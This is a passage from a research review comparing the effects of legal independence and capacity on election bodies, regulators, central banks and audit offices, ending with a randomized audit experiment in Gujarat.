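A further problem is that one point on an expert's scale of autonomy may not be as big a change as one point on a scale of capacity, or take as much money or effort to achieve. A government therefore could not use even an exact comparison of the coefficients to decide where to direct its efforts.

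The overlap between the autonomy rating and the management score could also account for the whole coefficient for actual independence. If one more point of autonomy raised the two answers on fairness and impartiality by one point each and left the other six unchanged, the score would rise by 2 ÷ 32, or 0.0625, which equals that coefficient. The result is therefore compatible with autonomy improving ratings of fairness but doing nothing for queues, voter information or the general management of the election. If the index left out the two fairness and impartiality questions, capacity might well rank ahead of independence.

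Birch and Van Ham found a strong association even though their outcome measure leaves out the authority's autonomy. The overlap therefore probably inflates James and Garnett's estimate but is unlikely to account for all of it.

The coefficient for legal independence is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.02, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.05. At the top of that range, moving from a ministry to an independent authority would have as large an effect as a full point of capacity. The data therefore cannot rule out a useful effect, although James and Garnett reasonably say that the legal model has no notable effect in their results. The estimate also excludes any effect that the law has through actual independence.

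Still, some of the countries with the best-run elections have no formally independent election authority. The five highest scores in James and Garnett's data belong to Finland, Costa Rica, Switzerland, Denmark and Taiwan, and of these, Denmark and Switzerland use the governmental model.

### From legal independence to actual independence

If law works by making an authority freer in practice, legal and actual independence should go together. Van Ham and Garnett tested this in a 2019 article that replaced the usual three-way label with details such as appointment procedures, control of the budget and formal powers. James and Garnett cite the article as evidence that legal structure shapes actual independence. Democratic Audit's *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* (2019), which summarizes the journal issue containing the article, describes legal and actual independence as "only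 weakly related" and recommends legal reform as one measure among several. Both descriptions can be true if the rules have some influence but much less than reformers hope.

*The Rise of Electoral Management Bodies* (Langford, Schiel and Wilson, 2022) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between a country's legal model and its election authority's actual autonomy. In a straight-line fit, the legal model accounts for 0.6% of the variation in autonomy. The correlation between autonomy and judicial independence was 0.78, which accounts for about 61%. Both ratings presumably reflect how democratic a country is in general, so the stronger correlation does not mean that courts create independent election authorities.

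Courts could help, though. Malawi's constitutional court overturned the 2019 election because the electoral commission had announced the results before dealing with complaints. The judges faced political threats but ordered a new vote, which the opposition won. A commission that expects such a court to review its work has a reason to resist the government, and perhaps an excuse to give the government for doing so.

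Trends over time are also discouraging for legal reform. Langford and colleagues counted 11 countries with independent electoral oversight in their constitutions in 1950 and 75 in 2013. The average autonomy of election authorities did not rise to match, but their average capacity increased, especially in democracies from the late 1970s. The set of countries behind these averages changed a great deal after 1950 as colonies became independent, so a flat average could hide gains in older states if newer ones started low.

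Nascimento (2026), in *Do Formal rules matter?*, used data on 157 elections to try to trace how law relates to actual independence, and how that independence relates to the quality of elections. Authorities whose heads had secure tenure tended to be more independent in practice, while those overseen by political parties tended to be less so. More surprisingly, formal control by the government was also associated with more actual independence. Nascimento suggests that a link to the government may bring an authority resources, stability and political support. If so, cutting that link to make an authority more independent could reduce its capacity.

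The second step is unreliable. Nascimento reports in the text that one more point of actual independence was associated with integrity scores 6.04 points higher on a 100-point scale, but this figure does not appear in the results table. The table's row labels seem to be misaligned, because the numbers given in the text for party oversight appear beside the label for secure tenure. Correcting the labels would give actual independence a coefficient of −2.32, which is not significantly different from zero, but the text assigns that number to government control. The analysis would have to be rerun to find out which is right, and until then the article adds little to the evidence that actual independence improves elections.

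### Money, staff and public confidence

Langford and colleagues studied 153 states between 1950 and 2019. They measured whether there was widespread concern before an election about its freedom and fairness, and widespread violence around it, rather than using a general rating of quality. Putting independent oversight in the constitution had no significant effect on concern. It was associated with slightly more violence, though the estimate was weak. In a further check, the three-way legal model had no effect on either outcome by itself, but data on that model cover far fewer years.

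Capacity was a better predictor than legal independence. In democracies, the estimated chance of widespread concern was about 70% for an authority with the lowest capacity and 42% for one with average capacity. In non-democracies, the figures were 54% and 44%. Across the same range of capacity, the estimated chance of violence fell from 72% to 32% in democracies, but only from 24% to 22% in non-democracies.

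The corresponding drop for autonomy was smaller. Moving from no autonomy to the average level was associated with a fall in violence from 55% to 44% in democracies and no change elsewhere. This doesn't prove that capacity matters more. Langford and colleagues discuss autonomy and capacity in separate models, so each estimate may include some of the other's effect. The average authority also scores higher on capacity (1.95) than on autonomy (1.3), so the capacity comparison covers a larger change. Per point, the fall in violence is still larger for capacity (about 21 percentage points) than for autonomy (about 8). But presumably few democracies have authorities with no capacity at all, and the steepest part of the curve depends on those cases.

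According to the study's conclusion, only capacity was associated with greater confidence in elections, but the regressions also show significantly less concern where authorities were more autonomous. The regressions are more reliable, so both capacity and autonomy probably matter.

Capacity raises confidence partly because the public often cannot tell a mistake from fraud. Langford and colleagues cite Robert Pastor's observation that people in poor countries, where elections are harder to run, easily mistake a technical fault for an attempt to steal the vote. An honest but badly equipped authority may therefore get a reputation for bias.

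The capacity figures in these studies come from expert ratings because budgets are hard to compare across countries. James, Garnett and colleagues obtained budgets from 46 countries for *Electoral management and the organisational determinants of electoral integrity*. Adjusted for prices, the budgets ranged from $39 per person in Zimbabwe to less than one cent in Afghanistan and Mozambique, and averaged about $7. Many of the bodies also received foreign help that was difficult to value, and 39 of the 72 countries surveyed reported some foreign assistance with elections.

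Comparisons within one country avoid many of these problems. Alistair Clark studied local election offices in the United Kingdom, where local government pays for much of the work. According to Langford and colleagues, he found that better-funded areas consistently outperformed the others. Langford and colleagues also cite work by James and Jervier showing that local authorities in England and Wales did less to engage the public before elections after the budget cuts that followed the 2008 financial crisis, and that turnout was then lower.

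The British studies are useful because the offices work under much the same law, so differences in legal independence cannot explain the results. But the studies are observational. A council that spends more on elections may also be better managed in other ways, and turnout changes for many reasons. Corrupt counting is also not the main worry in Britain. In the three-step model, these offices are already likely to report truthfully, so it is unsurprising that money makes the visible difference. Extra money is unlikely to have the same effect on an authority that takes orders from the president.

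Capacity also depends on more than money. In a survey of election staff in 51 countries, James found that authorities performed better when employees had more opportunity to take part in decisions. A larger budget would not by itself give employees that opportunity.

### Do bad elections cause independent commissions?

The weak results for legal independence may partly reflect reverse causation. Countries often create an independent commission because their elections have gone badly. Birch and Van Ham say that many countries in their sample did so, whereas most established democracies kept governmental or mixed systems that already worked. A simple comparison therefore finds most of the troubled elections in countries with independent commissions.

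Suppose that ten countries have trusted ministries and elections that score 80 out of 100, while twenty others have distrusted ministries and elections that score 40. The twenty switch to independent commissions, which raise each country's score by 10 points. A researcher who later compares the two groups finds an average of 80 under ministries and 50 under commissions, so the commissions appear to lower scores by 30 points even though they raised them by 10.

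Birch and Van Ham's data show some signs of reverse causation. In the raw comparison, countries with the governmental model had cleaner elections than countries with independent authorities. When Birch and Van Ham left out the established democracies, the relationship between independence and clean elections turned positive, as one would expect if including those countries had masked a benefit. But it was still not significant, so although reverse causation can explain the negative relationship, the data don't show that commissions do much good. Reverse causation could also explain the weak link that Langford and colleagues found between constitutional oversight and violence, since a country with violent elections has more reason to write safeguards into its constitution.

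Statistical controls for wealth and democracy remove part of the problem, but two countries with the same income and democracy score can still have very different histories of electoral fraud. Birch and Van Ham also repeated the analysis using only elections from 2007 to 2012, after the legal data were collected in 2006, and found much the same results. This check rules out the possibility that those elections led to the legal arrangements, but earlier fraud could still have done so. For example, a country might have set up a commission in 1995 after a stolen election and still have been struggling in 2007.

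The same kind of bias that makes the worldwide estimates too low could make Hartlyn and colleagues' estimate for independent authorities too high. They describe several reasons for politicians to accept an independent authority. Some face a mobilised opposition or need legitimacy, some belong to parties that are divided about committing fraud, and some misjudge how well the authority will work. In a country where the main parties have already decided to stop cheating, that decision may produce both the new commission and the cleaner elections. Hartlyn and colleagues allow for the level of democracy in the year before each election, which helps, but parties can strike a bargain before the country's democracy score improves.

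Actual independence is at least as exposed to this problem as legal independence. A government that intends to rig an election will pressure the election authority and intimidate voters. Low autonomy and a dirty election then appear together because the government wanted both, and protecting the authority might only have pushed the cheating elsewhere. In Hartlyn and colleagues' data, 71% of the elections in which a sitting president ran and won were flawed or unacceptable, compared with 15% of those in which the ruling party lost power. The comparison exaggerates the influence of officeholders' ambitions because cheating helps presidents win, but those ambitions evidently matter a great deal. A fixed-effects model does not solve this problem, because the people in office change from one election to the next within the same country.

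An election authority may thus be rated highly for actual independence partly because nobody tried to interfere with it, which does not show that it could resist interference. This is a serious limitation for anyone designing an oversight body, because legislators can write a statute or approve a budget but cannot ensure that independence in practice will follow.

Capacity has a similar weakness in the cross-national data, because a government that wants a clean election will also be willing to pay for one. The British studies are less vulnerable to this problem, since a council that underfunds its election office is probably short of money or has other priorities, and is unlikely to be trying to rig a national vote. Legal independence is difficult to compare in the same way because it usually varies between countries rather than between neighbouring towns. The best alternative is to study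 countries before and after they change their legal model, but such changes are rare.

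## Cross-national studies of other regulators and audit offices

Countries seldom change who runs their elections, but in recent decades they have created many regulators and rewritten the statutes of existing ones. Researchers therefore have more variation to study, and they can score each statute in detail instead of sorting agencies into three types. Evidence from Western Europe suggests that legal protection makes a regulator's head somewhat harder to remove, though governments often respond by appointing a friendlier one. Fewer studies examine whether protected regulators do better work. The most useful of these, on competition authorities, finds that legal independence and staff numbers are both associated with higher quality.

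### From statute to practice

Maggetti examined 16 agencies in depth with fuzzy-set analysis, which tests for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome but does not estimate each condition's average effect. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, summarizes the analysis as finding that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. The factors that mattered were the agency's age, its membership of European networks of regulators, and the number of veto players, meaning the parties or institutions whose agreement a government needs to act.

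Legal protection could still help without being necessary or sufficient, as a seat belt does in a crash. Finding out whether it does requires data on more agencies and an estimate of the average effect.

Hanretty and Koop measured the actual independence of 87 agencies in 17 Western European countries. They collected the dates in office of 321 agency heads and calculated two numbers for each agency. Turnover is one divided by the heads' average tenure in years, so an agency whose heads last five years on average scores 0.2. Vulnerability is the share of changes of government after which the agency got a new head within six months. They put the two numbers on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the sign, so that a higher score means more actual independence.

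With the rule of law, veto players and other factors held constant, agencies with more legal protection were freer in practice. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence (a typical difference between agencies) added a little over 0.2 to the score for practical independence, which has a standard deviation of 0.82. A similar increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, added 0.56. Moving from the weakest statute in the sample to the strongest would add only about 1.1, half the difference between the scores of Greece's and Germany's financial markets regulators.

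The finding is also fragile. Without controls, the correlation between formal and actual independence is just 0.03. This raw comparison could hide a real benefit, because governments with few veto players tend to give their regulators more legal protection and also find it easier to interfere. But the adjusted estimate then depends on having the right controls. It also depends on the six-month window. When Hanretty and Koop allowed nine or twelve months after a change of government, the effect of formal independence was no longer statistically significant.

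The vulnerability measure may not capture much political interference. Average turnover in the sample is 0.19 a year, so about 9.5% of agencies should change heads in any six months. Average vulnerability is 9%, so agency heads seem to have left about as often after a change of government as at any other time. Western European governments may mostly leave them alone, or may apply pressure in ways that have little to do with when the last election was held.

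Governments can legally remove an agency head by declining to reappoint them when their term ends. Hanretty and Koop found that governments did this far more often than they dismissed agency heads outright, which was rare. Abel Mateus, who chaired Portugal's competition authority, was not reappointed after disputes with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities. A rule against dismissal does not prevent this. A single, longer, non-renewable term would protect agency heads better, because the government could not offer or withhold reappointment.

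Long tenure could also mean obedience. Hanretty and Koop found that 18 of the 26 heads who had served for twelve years or more ran agencies with a vulnerability of zero. This is weak evidence against obedience, since a head who agreed with every government would also survive every change of government. Their biographical evidence is better. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, successfully opposed the Swedish government's plan to dam a river and later served under two conservative governments.

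### Choosing a friendly head

A statute can forbid a minister to dismiss the head of a regulator, but it can do much less to stop the minister from appointing an ally. Ennser-Jedenastik studied about 700 top-level appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as government allies if, for example, they had held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate or worked for its politicians. He measured legal independence with the parts of Gilardi's index that cover agency heads and boards.

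In the fifth of appointments made to the least legally independent agencies, 14% of appointees were government allies. The share was about 20% in the middle three fifths and 35% in the top fifth. Ennser-Jedenastik then controlled for the agency's size and age, the rule of law and other factors. The estimated probability that an appointee was an ally rose from 3% at the lowest level of legal independence to 26% at the highest when the model allowed for differences between countries, and to 28% when it allowed for differences between sectors. In the raw figures, most of this increase seems to come at the top of the range, so the steady rise in the model partly reflects the shape of the curve it assumes.

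His explanation is that politicians who give up formal control try to regain some of it informally. This fits his finding that the odds of choosing an ally were nearly three times higher for the chief executive's post than for other senior posts. Patronage could also explain part of the pattern, because an independent agency may offer attractive jobs in a country where parties cannot easily fill the central civil service. Countries with a lot of patronage may also pass stronger statutes to reassure investors, but this is less likely to be the full explanation because the relationship also holds among agencies in the same country.

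Hanretty and Koop counted regulators' departures, whereas Ennser-Jedenastik counted appointments. Their seemingly conflicting results are compatible if a government that cannot easily remove a regulator takes more care over whom it appoints.

In an earlier study, Ennser-Jedenastik found that ties to the opposition shortened agency heads' careers where the agency had little legal protection, but that strong legal independence protected them. An ally with a secure term can therefore outlast the government that made the appointment, leaving the next government with a regulator it neither chose nor controls. Such a regulator is independent of ministers, although reformers presumably intended a less partisan kind of independence.

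A regulator with party ties doesn't necessarily take instructions, and a former minister may know the industry well. Still, the first appointment is a concern for anyone who relies on secure tenure. In the same model, capacity matters less. Larger agencies were slightly more likely to receive party allies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Central bank governors

Economists first studied this problem in central banks. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) compared legal independence with the turnover of governors. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor better predicted high inflation. The usual interpretation is that the law matters only where politicians follow it. However, turnover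 is an awkward measure because a government may dismiss a governor for letting inflation rise.

Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2023), in *(In)dependent Central Banks*, built an index from 0 to 1 of how independent central bank governors appeared when they took office. It covers 316 appointments in 57 countries between 1985 and 2020. For each governor, the index combines biographical facts, such as previous work for the government, with international press coverage and the opinions of academic economists, 289 of whom answered a survey.

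Countries whose central banks had more legal independence did not appoint more independent governors. Even reforms to the rules on governors' appointment, dismissal and length of term did not go with more independent appointments. Where the central bank also had more control over policy or its own finances, reforms to protect the governor went with clearly less independent appointments, as one would expect if politicians care more about who holds a post when it has more power. The gap between law and practice was smaller in countries under outside pressure, such as those joining the European Union or receiving support from the International Monetary Fund.

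Ioannidou and colleagues used the countries and years of a 1993 study by Alesina and Summers to reproduce the well-known result that countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation. When they extended the sample, that correlation fell close to zero, but governors' independence was still correlated with lower inflation. Governors' independence was also correlated with fewer financial crises, while legal independence was not.

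The longer period may not be a fair test of the law, because legal independence spread widely during it and inflation fell in much of the world, leaving less variation to explain. The governor index is open to hindsight bias, since economists surveyed years later about how independent a governor looked on appointment probably remember what inflation did next. The biographical facts are less open to hindsight, but they are only one part of the index.

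This is weak evidence about capacity. Central banks usually have their own income and well-paid economists, so a shortage of money rarely keeps them from doing their job.

### Competition authorities

Koop and Hanretty (2018), in *Political independence, accountability, and the quality of regulatory decision-making*, included legal independence and staff numbers in the same model. They used 315 yearly observations of competition authorities, which police cartels and mergers, in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014.

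Their measure of independence avoids several problems of earlier indices. It uses 18 items from each authority's statute, with statistically estimated weights instead of equal ones. Reporting duties and legal powers have separate scores. The model also leaves out expert ratings of actual independence. Including them could hide much of the law's effect, as may have happened in James and Garnett's study of elections.

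Koop and Hanretty measured quality by the one to five stars that *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication, awards each authority every year. The stars are based on a survey of people who deal with the authorities, mainly lawyers and economists, and on the judgement of the publication's staff. They assumed in their model that each authority has an underlying level of quality and gains another star each time that level passes a threshold.

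| Factor | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Formal independence | 0.757 | 0.235 |
| Staff working on competition (logarithm) | 0.840 | 0.254 |
| Legal powers | 0.984 | 0.254 |
| Formal accountability to politicians | −0.696 | 0.336 |
| Effectiveness of the country's government | 2.033 | 0.470 |

Legal independence and staff are both clearly associated with better ratings, but comparing 0.757 with 0.840 doesn't show which association is stronger, because the units differ. Koop and Hanretty calculate that an authority that is average in every respect has a 20% chance of earning four stars or more. Moving its legal independence into the top fifth of the sample raises that chance to just over 40%, while hiring 100 more staff raises it by less.

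This makes the law look more powerful than staff, but the two changes are not of similar size. A move to the top fifth is a large legal reform. A hundred extra people would more than double the staff of half the authorities in the data, yet would hardly be noticeable at the largest ones. Because the model uses the logarithm of staff numbers, each doubling has the same estimated effect, whatever the starting point:

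doubling the staff: 0.840 × ln 2 ≈ 0.58

A real legal reform gives a scale for comparison. Changes to the rules of Portugal's authority in 2014 raised its independence score from 0.91 to 1.73:

Portugal's reform: 0.757 × (1.73 − 0.91) ≈ 0.62

By this estimate, substantially revising the statute has about the same effect as doubling the workforce. A government could double a staff of 20 for a modest sum, so a small authority might do better to hire first, but doubling a staff of 400 would cost so much that revising the statute might be less expensive.

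Individual authorities show how loose these relationships are. Germany's Federal Cartel Office scored −1.44 for legal independence but had five stars by 2014, while Turkey's authority scored 1.48 and had three. Ratings also did not always rise after reforms that increased legal independence. Greece raised its authority's score from 0.08 to 1.25 in 2012, and the rating rose from two and a half stars to three and a half by 2014. The Netherlands raised its score from −0.10 to 0.38 when it set up a new authority in 2013, but the rating fell from four stars to three and a half.

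The ratings may exaggerate the effects of both staffing and independence. The publication's staff consider budget and personnel figures when they award stars, so a large authority may gain stars partly for its size. They also reward authorities that take on politically sensitive cases, including cases against former state-owned companies, which is close to the definition of independence from government. In the year for which Koop and Hanretty give a figure, only about one in seven of the experts invited to the survey replied.

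The effect of staffing was no longer significant when Koop and Hanretty measured staff relative to the size of the economy instead of using the number of staff. If understaffing were the main problem, the relative measure should work better, because a bigger economy presumably produces more mergers and cartels. One explanation is that large authorities in large countries are better known to the people who rate them. Another is that even a small country's authority needs certain specialists, such as someone who can model the effects of a merger, and a team of 17 may have no room for them.

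The result for independence is more reliable but has limits. The sample contains only authorities outside the ministries, so it cannot show whether independent agencies perform better than government departments. Koop and Hanretty also controlled for the effectiveness of each country's government, using a World Bank indicator that partly measures the civil service's freedom from political pressure. Adding this and the other controls reduced the coefficient for independence by about a fifth, from 0.968 to 0.757, and some of that reduction may have been a real effect of the law.

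It is easier to see why independence would make an authority more willing to offend than why it would improve the authority's analysis. Koop and Hanretty suggest that an independent agency can more easily hire outside experts and need not consult generalists in a ministry. They also discuss a model by Gailmard and Patty in which officials invest in expertise only if they care about policy and expect to keep their jobs. In that model, secure tenure helps build capacity, though it may also allow officials who don't care about policy to do very little.

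To guard against this, reformers often require independent agencies to report to parliament or the government. Koop and Hanretty expected such duties to improve performance, but authorities with more of them had lower ratings. The relationship wasn't statistically significant in every version of the model. Annual plans and itemised budgets take time to prepare, and an agency that must explain itself to politicians may start to anticipate what they want. Koop and Hanretty tested whether poor ratings had led governments to impose more reporting and found no evidence of it. The results suggest that routine paperwork doesn't make an agency better, but they offer little evidence about more searching forms of scrutiny.

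### Securities regulators

Securities regulators protect investors by policing companies, brokers and stock markets. Earlier researchers had scored these regulators' formal powers and found that the scores did not predict the size of a country's stock market. The World Bank concluded that public enforcement mattered less than private lawsuits and disclosure. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, suspected that formal powers were the wrong measure, and instead used the regulator's staff relative to population and its budget relative to the economy.

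Jackson and Roe found that countries with better-resourced regulators had larger stock markets, more trading, more listed companies and more new listings. When they tested resources against formal powers, resources were the stronger predictor. Resources were also about as important as disclosure rules and more important than rules on private liability. The results weakened when Jackson and Roe reduced the influence of unusual countries, but resources still predicted market outcomes at least as well as the measures of private enforcement did.

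This favours capacity over law, but the law here concerns powers, not independence. A regulator might be able to impose enormous fines even though the minister can dismiss its head by letter. The comparison also relied on poor legal measures. The two leading indices of formal powers did not correlate with each other, so at least one of them must have measured those powers badly.

A bigger problem is that causation could run the other way, because a country with many listed companies needs more people to supervise them. Suppose two countries each have 500 listed companies and 100 supervisors, but one has a million inhabitants and the other ten million. The smaller country has ten times as many supervisors and companies per person, even if supervision has no effect. Jackson and Roe think causation probably runs both ways, since voters who own shares will also demand protection. They lacked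 the data to follow changes within countries.

Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014), in *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, instead followed one regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission, from shortly after the Second World War to 2010. They found that increases in its resources led to more enforcement activity and better compliance by firms. Differences between countries cannot explain this result, but scandals might, because a scandal can both persuade legislators to raise the regulator's budget and frighten companies into behaving better. Compliance is still much closer to a regulator's purpose than the size of the stock market is.

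### Audit offices and human rights institutions

National audit offices, which examine how governments spend public money, are the closest public-sector equivalent of an AI auditor. The evidence on the effects of their independence is mixed. Blume and Voigt, in *Does Organizational Design of Supreme Audit Institutions Matter?* (2011), found no clear effect of audit offices' independence or mandate on fiscal policy, government effectiveness or productivity. Their one notable result was higher perceived corruption in countries where the audit office is organised as a court.

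Gustavson and Sundström reached a more favourable conclusion in *Organizing the Audit Society* (2018). They found less public sector corruption in countries with good auditing, which they defined by the auditors' independence, professionalism and orientation towards the public as the party they serve. Combining these qualities makes sense if an auditor needs all of them, but the combined measure cannot show whether a country with honest, unskilled auditors would gain more from spending on training or on redrafting the audit act. Corruption also affects audit offices, since a corrupt government has good reason to appoint bad auditors.

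In *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?* (2017), Linos and Pegram found that formal safeguards contributed to the effectiveness of human rights institutions, even under authoritarian governments. These public bodies are a harder test of legal safeguards because they often investigate abuses by the same government that created them, and many operate in countries where courts are weak.

This is evidence against the view that law helps only where politicians already respect it. A threatened institution might be able to cite a written safeguard to foreign governments, donors or its own supporters. But a government that agrees to strong safeguards may have intended to tolerate the institution anyway, so the safeguards probably don't explain the whole result.

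### Why sectors differ

These studies disagree partly because the bodies they cover do different work. A central bank's most visible decision is where to set interest rates, which a small group can decide. The main danger is that a politician wants a different rate. Ioannidou and colleagues recount that in 1971 President Nixon pressed Arthur Burns, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, to lower rates before an election. Burns already had enough economists, so more staff would have done little for him, but a stronger position or a stronger character might have helped.

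A securities regulator has far more to oversee than a central bank. Its staff monitor trading, examine brokers, investigate companies and update the rules, and most of these tasks take many hours of skilled work. Few politicians care about any particular broker. In the three-step model, the weak point is therefore more likely to be finding a fault than reporting it, so budgets should matter more for a securities regulator than for a central bank.

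Both independence and staff predict the ratings of competition authorities. This may be because analysing a merger takes specialists and time, and ministers care about some of the results, particularly when a case involves a national champion or a formerly state-owned company. National audit offices are probably in a similar position, except that all their cases concern the government.

These studies mostly leave out independence from the regulated firms. Koop and Hanretty warn that an agency responsible for a single industry is much more likely to be captured by the firms it regulates than a competition authority, which oversees the whole economy. Their earlier index ranked an agency funded entirely by industry fees as the most independent, but their later index, for competition authorities, ranks it as the least independent. The later ranking fits better with concern about the industry's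 influence than with concern about the finance ministry's.

Courts also explain part of the variation in actual independence. The rule of law had the largest effect in Hanretty and Koop's study, and courts outside the country can help where national ones do not. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) examines cases in which European governments tried to take powers back from their regulators. European Union legislation, backed by decisions of the European Commission and the EU's court, significantly obstructed these attempts, and sometimes the threat of legal action was enough.

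A court can enforce only what a statute spells out. A judge can reinstate a regulator whom a minister has dismissed illegally, or stop a government from taking back a power that EU law guarantees. If the minister waits for the regulator's term to end and then appoints a friend, the court usually has nothing to overturn. This would explain why legal protection appears to help in studies of tenure but fails to help, or even backfires, in studies of appointments.

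Jordana and Rosas studied banking regulators in 81 countries and concluded that the benefits of independence depended largely on the country's political context. Most results for other regulators come from established democracies, where governments usually obey court orders, so these results probably show what legal protection can achieve under fairly good conditions.

| Study | Factor tested | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
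|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maggetti | Formal independence and political conditions | Actual independence | Formal independence neither necessary nor sufficient | Too few agencies to estimate an average effect |
| Hanretty and Koop | Formal independence | Turnover of agency heads | Modest benefit; rule of law matters more | Result depends on controls and time window |
| Ennser-Jedenastik | Formal independence; staff | Appointment of government allies | More allies in protected agencies; staff not significant | Party ties do not prove obedience |
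| Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti | Legal independence; governor turnover | Inflation | Law matters in industrial countries, turnover in developing ones | Inflation may cause turnover |
| Ioannidou and colleagues | Legal independence; governors' independence | Governor appointments; inflation | Only governors' independence goes with lower inflation | Experts may judge with hindsight |
| Koop and Hanretty | Formal independence; staff; powers | Quality ratings | All three go with better ratings | Raters consider staffing and political courage |
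| Jackson and Roe | Staff and budget; formal powers | Size of stock markets | Resources predict better than powers | Larger markets need more supervisors |
| Lohse and colleagues | Budget of one regulator | Compliance by firms | More resources, better compliance | Scandals may raise both |
| Blume and Voigt | Independence and design of audit offices | Fiscal policy, government effectiveness, productivity | No clear effect of independence | Outcomes depend on much besides auditing |
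| Gustavson and Sundström | Independence and professionalism combined | Corruption | Better auditing, less corruption | Cannot separate independence from skill |
| Linos and Pegram | Formal safeguards | Effectiveness of human rights institutions | Safeguards help, even under authoritarian rule | Tolerant governments may adopt stronger safeguards |

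## Experiments and natural experiments that change one factor

Comparisons between existing regulators can mislead because regulators do not get their staff or legal protection at random. Manela (2018), discussing *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, gave two examples from banking. Supervisors may pay most attention to the riskiest banks, which would make supervision appear to cause risk. A bad economy can also make banks riskier while reducing supervision, so that weak supervision appears to cause harm that the economy caused.

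The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how large the first problem can be. It visits half of its plants less than once a year, but may visit the plants it expects to be the dirtiest ten times. A comparison of visits with emissions would probably show that the most inspected plants were among the worst polluters. Controlling for a plant's size and industry would only partly help, because inspectors also use what they know about particular plants, which a researcher may not know.

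If a lottery decides which plants get extra visits, the two groups should be alike in everything else, including things nobody measured. Any later difference too large to be luck must then come from the visits. In a natural experiment, an outside event takes the place of the lottery, and the researcher has to show that the event didn't mainly hit banks or plants that were already heading for trouble.

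Experiments can only test factors that someone is willing to assign at random, however, and no legislature is likely to assign secure tenure to agency heads that way. The two experiments in Gujarat changed auditors' independence from the companies they examine and the number of visits by state inspectors. Neither changed legal independence from government, which most of the cross-national studies measure, so they cannot settle the disagreements among those studies.

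### Paying auditors from a central fund

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons. They measure pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and send a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

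The scheme has several written safeguards. Audit teams need technical qualifications and must renew their certificates every two years. A team can audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm cannot audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator can strike off an auditor who files inaccurate reports. But the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the scheme produced unreliable information. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants that stayed under the old system during the study paid about 24,000 on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors therefore cannot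 have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator assumed the reports were wrong and gave them little more than a formal review.

The low fees were at least partly a result of the auditors' dependence on the plants. A plant that only wants a clean report has no reason to pay for real measurements, and an auditor who knows in advance what the report will say can save money by not taking them. Competition for clients then pushes the fee below the cost of a proper audit. A researcher who used fees to measure capacity would conclude that these auditors needed bigger budgets, and would miss why their budgets were small.

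Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for some of the plants. Their sample was all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. A lottery put 233 plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones.

Under the new rules, plants could no longer choose their auditor. The researchers randomly assigned each plant a certified firm from those that had volunteered. Under the old system, an auditor could win clients by being known as lenient, but that reputation no longer brought in business from these plants.

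A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, set at 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. This was nearly twice what the other plants reported paying, but auditors had to spend most of the increase on actual work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would receive an extra 21,000 rupees and spend an extra 26,000 on travel, samples and laboratory tests. The average firm in that position therefore made slightly less profit from honest work under the new system than from inventing figures under the old one.

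Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and tested for the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat measurement. The rules set no penalty for inaccurate readings in the first year, though auditors may have guessed that a bad record would lose them future work.

In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy, which the researchers judged by comparing each auditor's readings with the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000 rupees (0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000), so paying for accuracy did not raise the total spent on fees.

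### False reports

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them. Duflo and colleagues could then compare reported pollution with true pollution under both sets of rules.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges placed 19% there. Auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, and the colleges found 59%. The auditors evidently made up many of their figures, choosing ones that were within the limit but not suspiciously low. If the cluster had come from plants spending just enough on filters to stay legal, the colleges would have found it too.

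Across all the pollutants, the regression results imply the following shares of readings within the legal limit.

| Source of the reading | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Repeat measurements | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference (percentage points) | 28.8 | 5.4 |

The new rules therefore removed about 81% of the false reports of compliance. For boiler smoke, auditors under the new system still reported 39% of plants as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

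These figures also give a rough combined value for the first two steps of the three-step model, finding a fault and truthfully reporting it. Under the old system, 44.3% of readings were true violations and auditors reported 15.5% as violations, so the regulator learned of roughly 35% of the violations (15.5 ÷ 44.3). Under the new system, it learned of 86% (33.1 ÷ 38.5). Both percentages assume that auditors never reported a false violation.

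The data cannot separate the two steps. An auditor who hid a bad reading looks the same as one who never took the sample.

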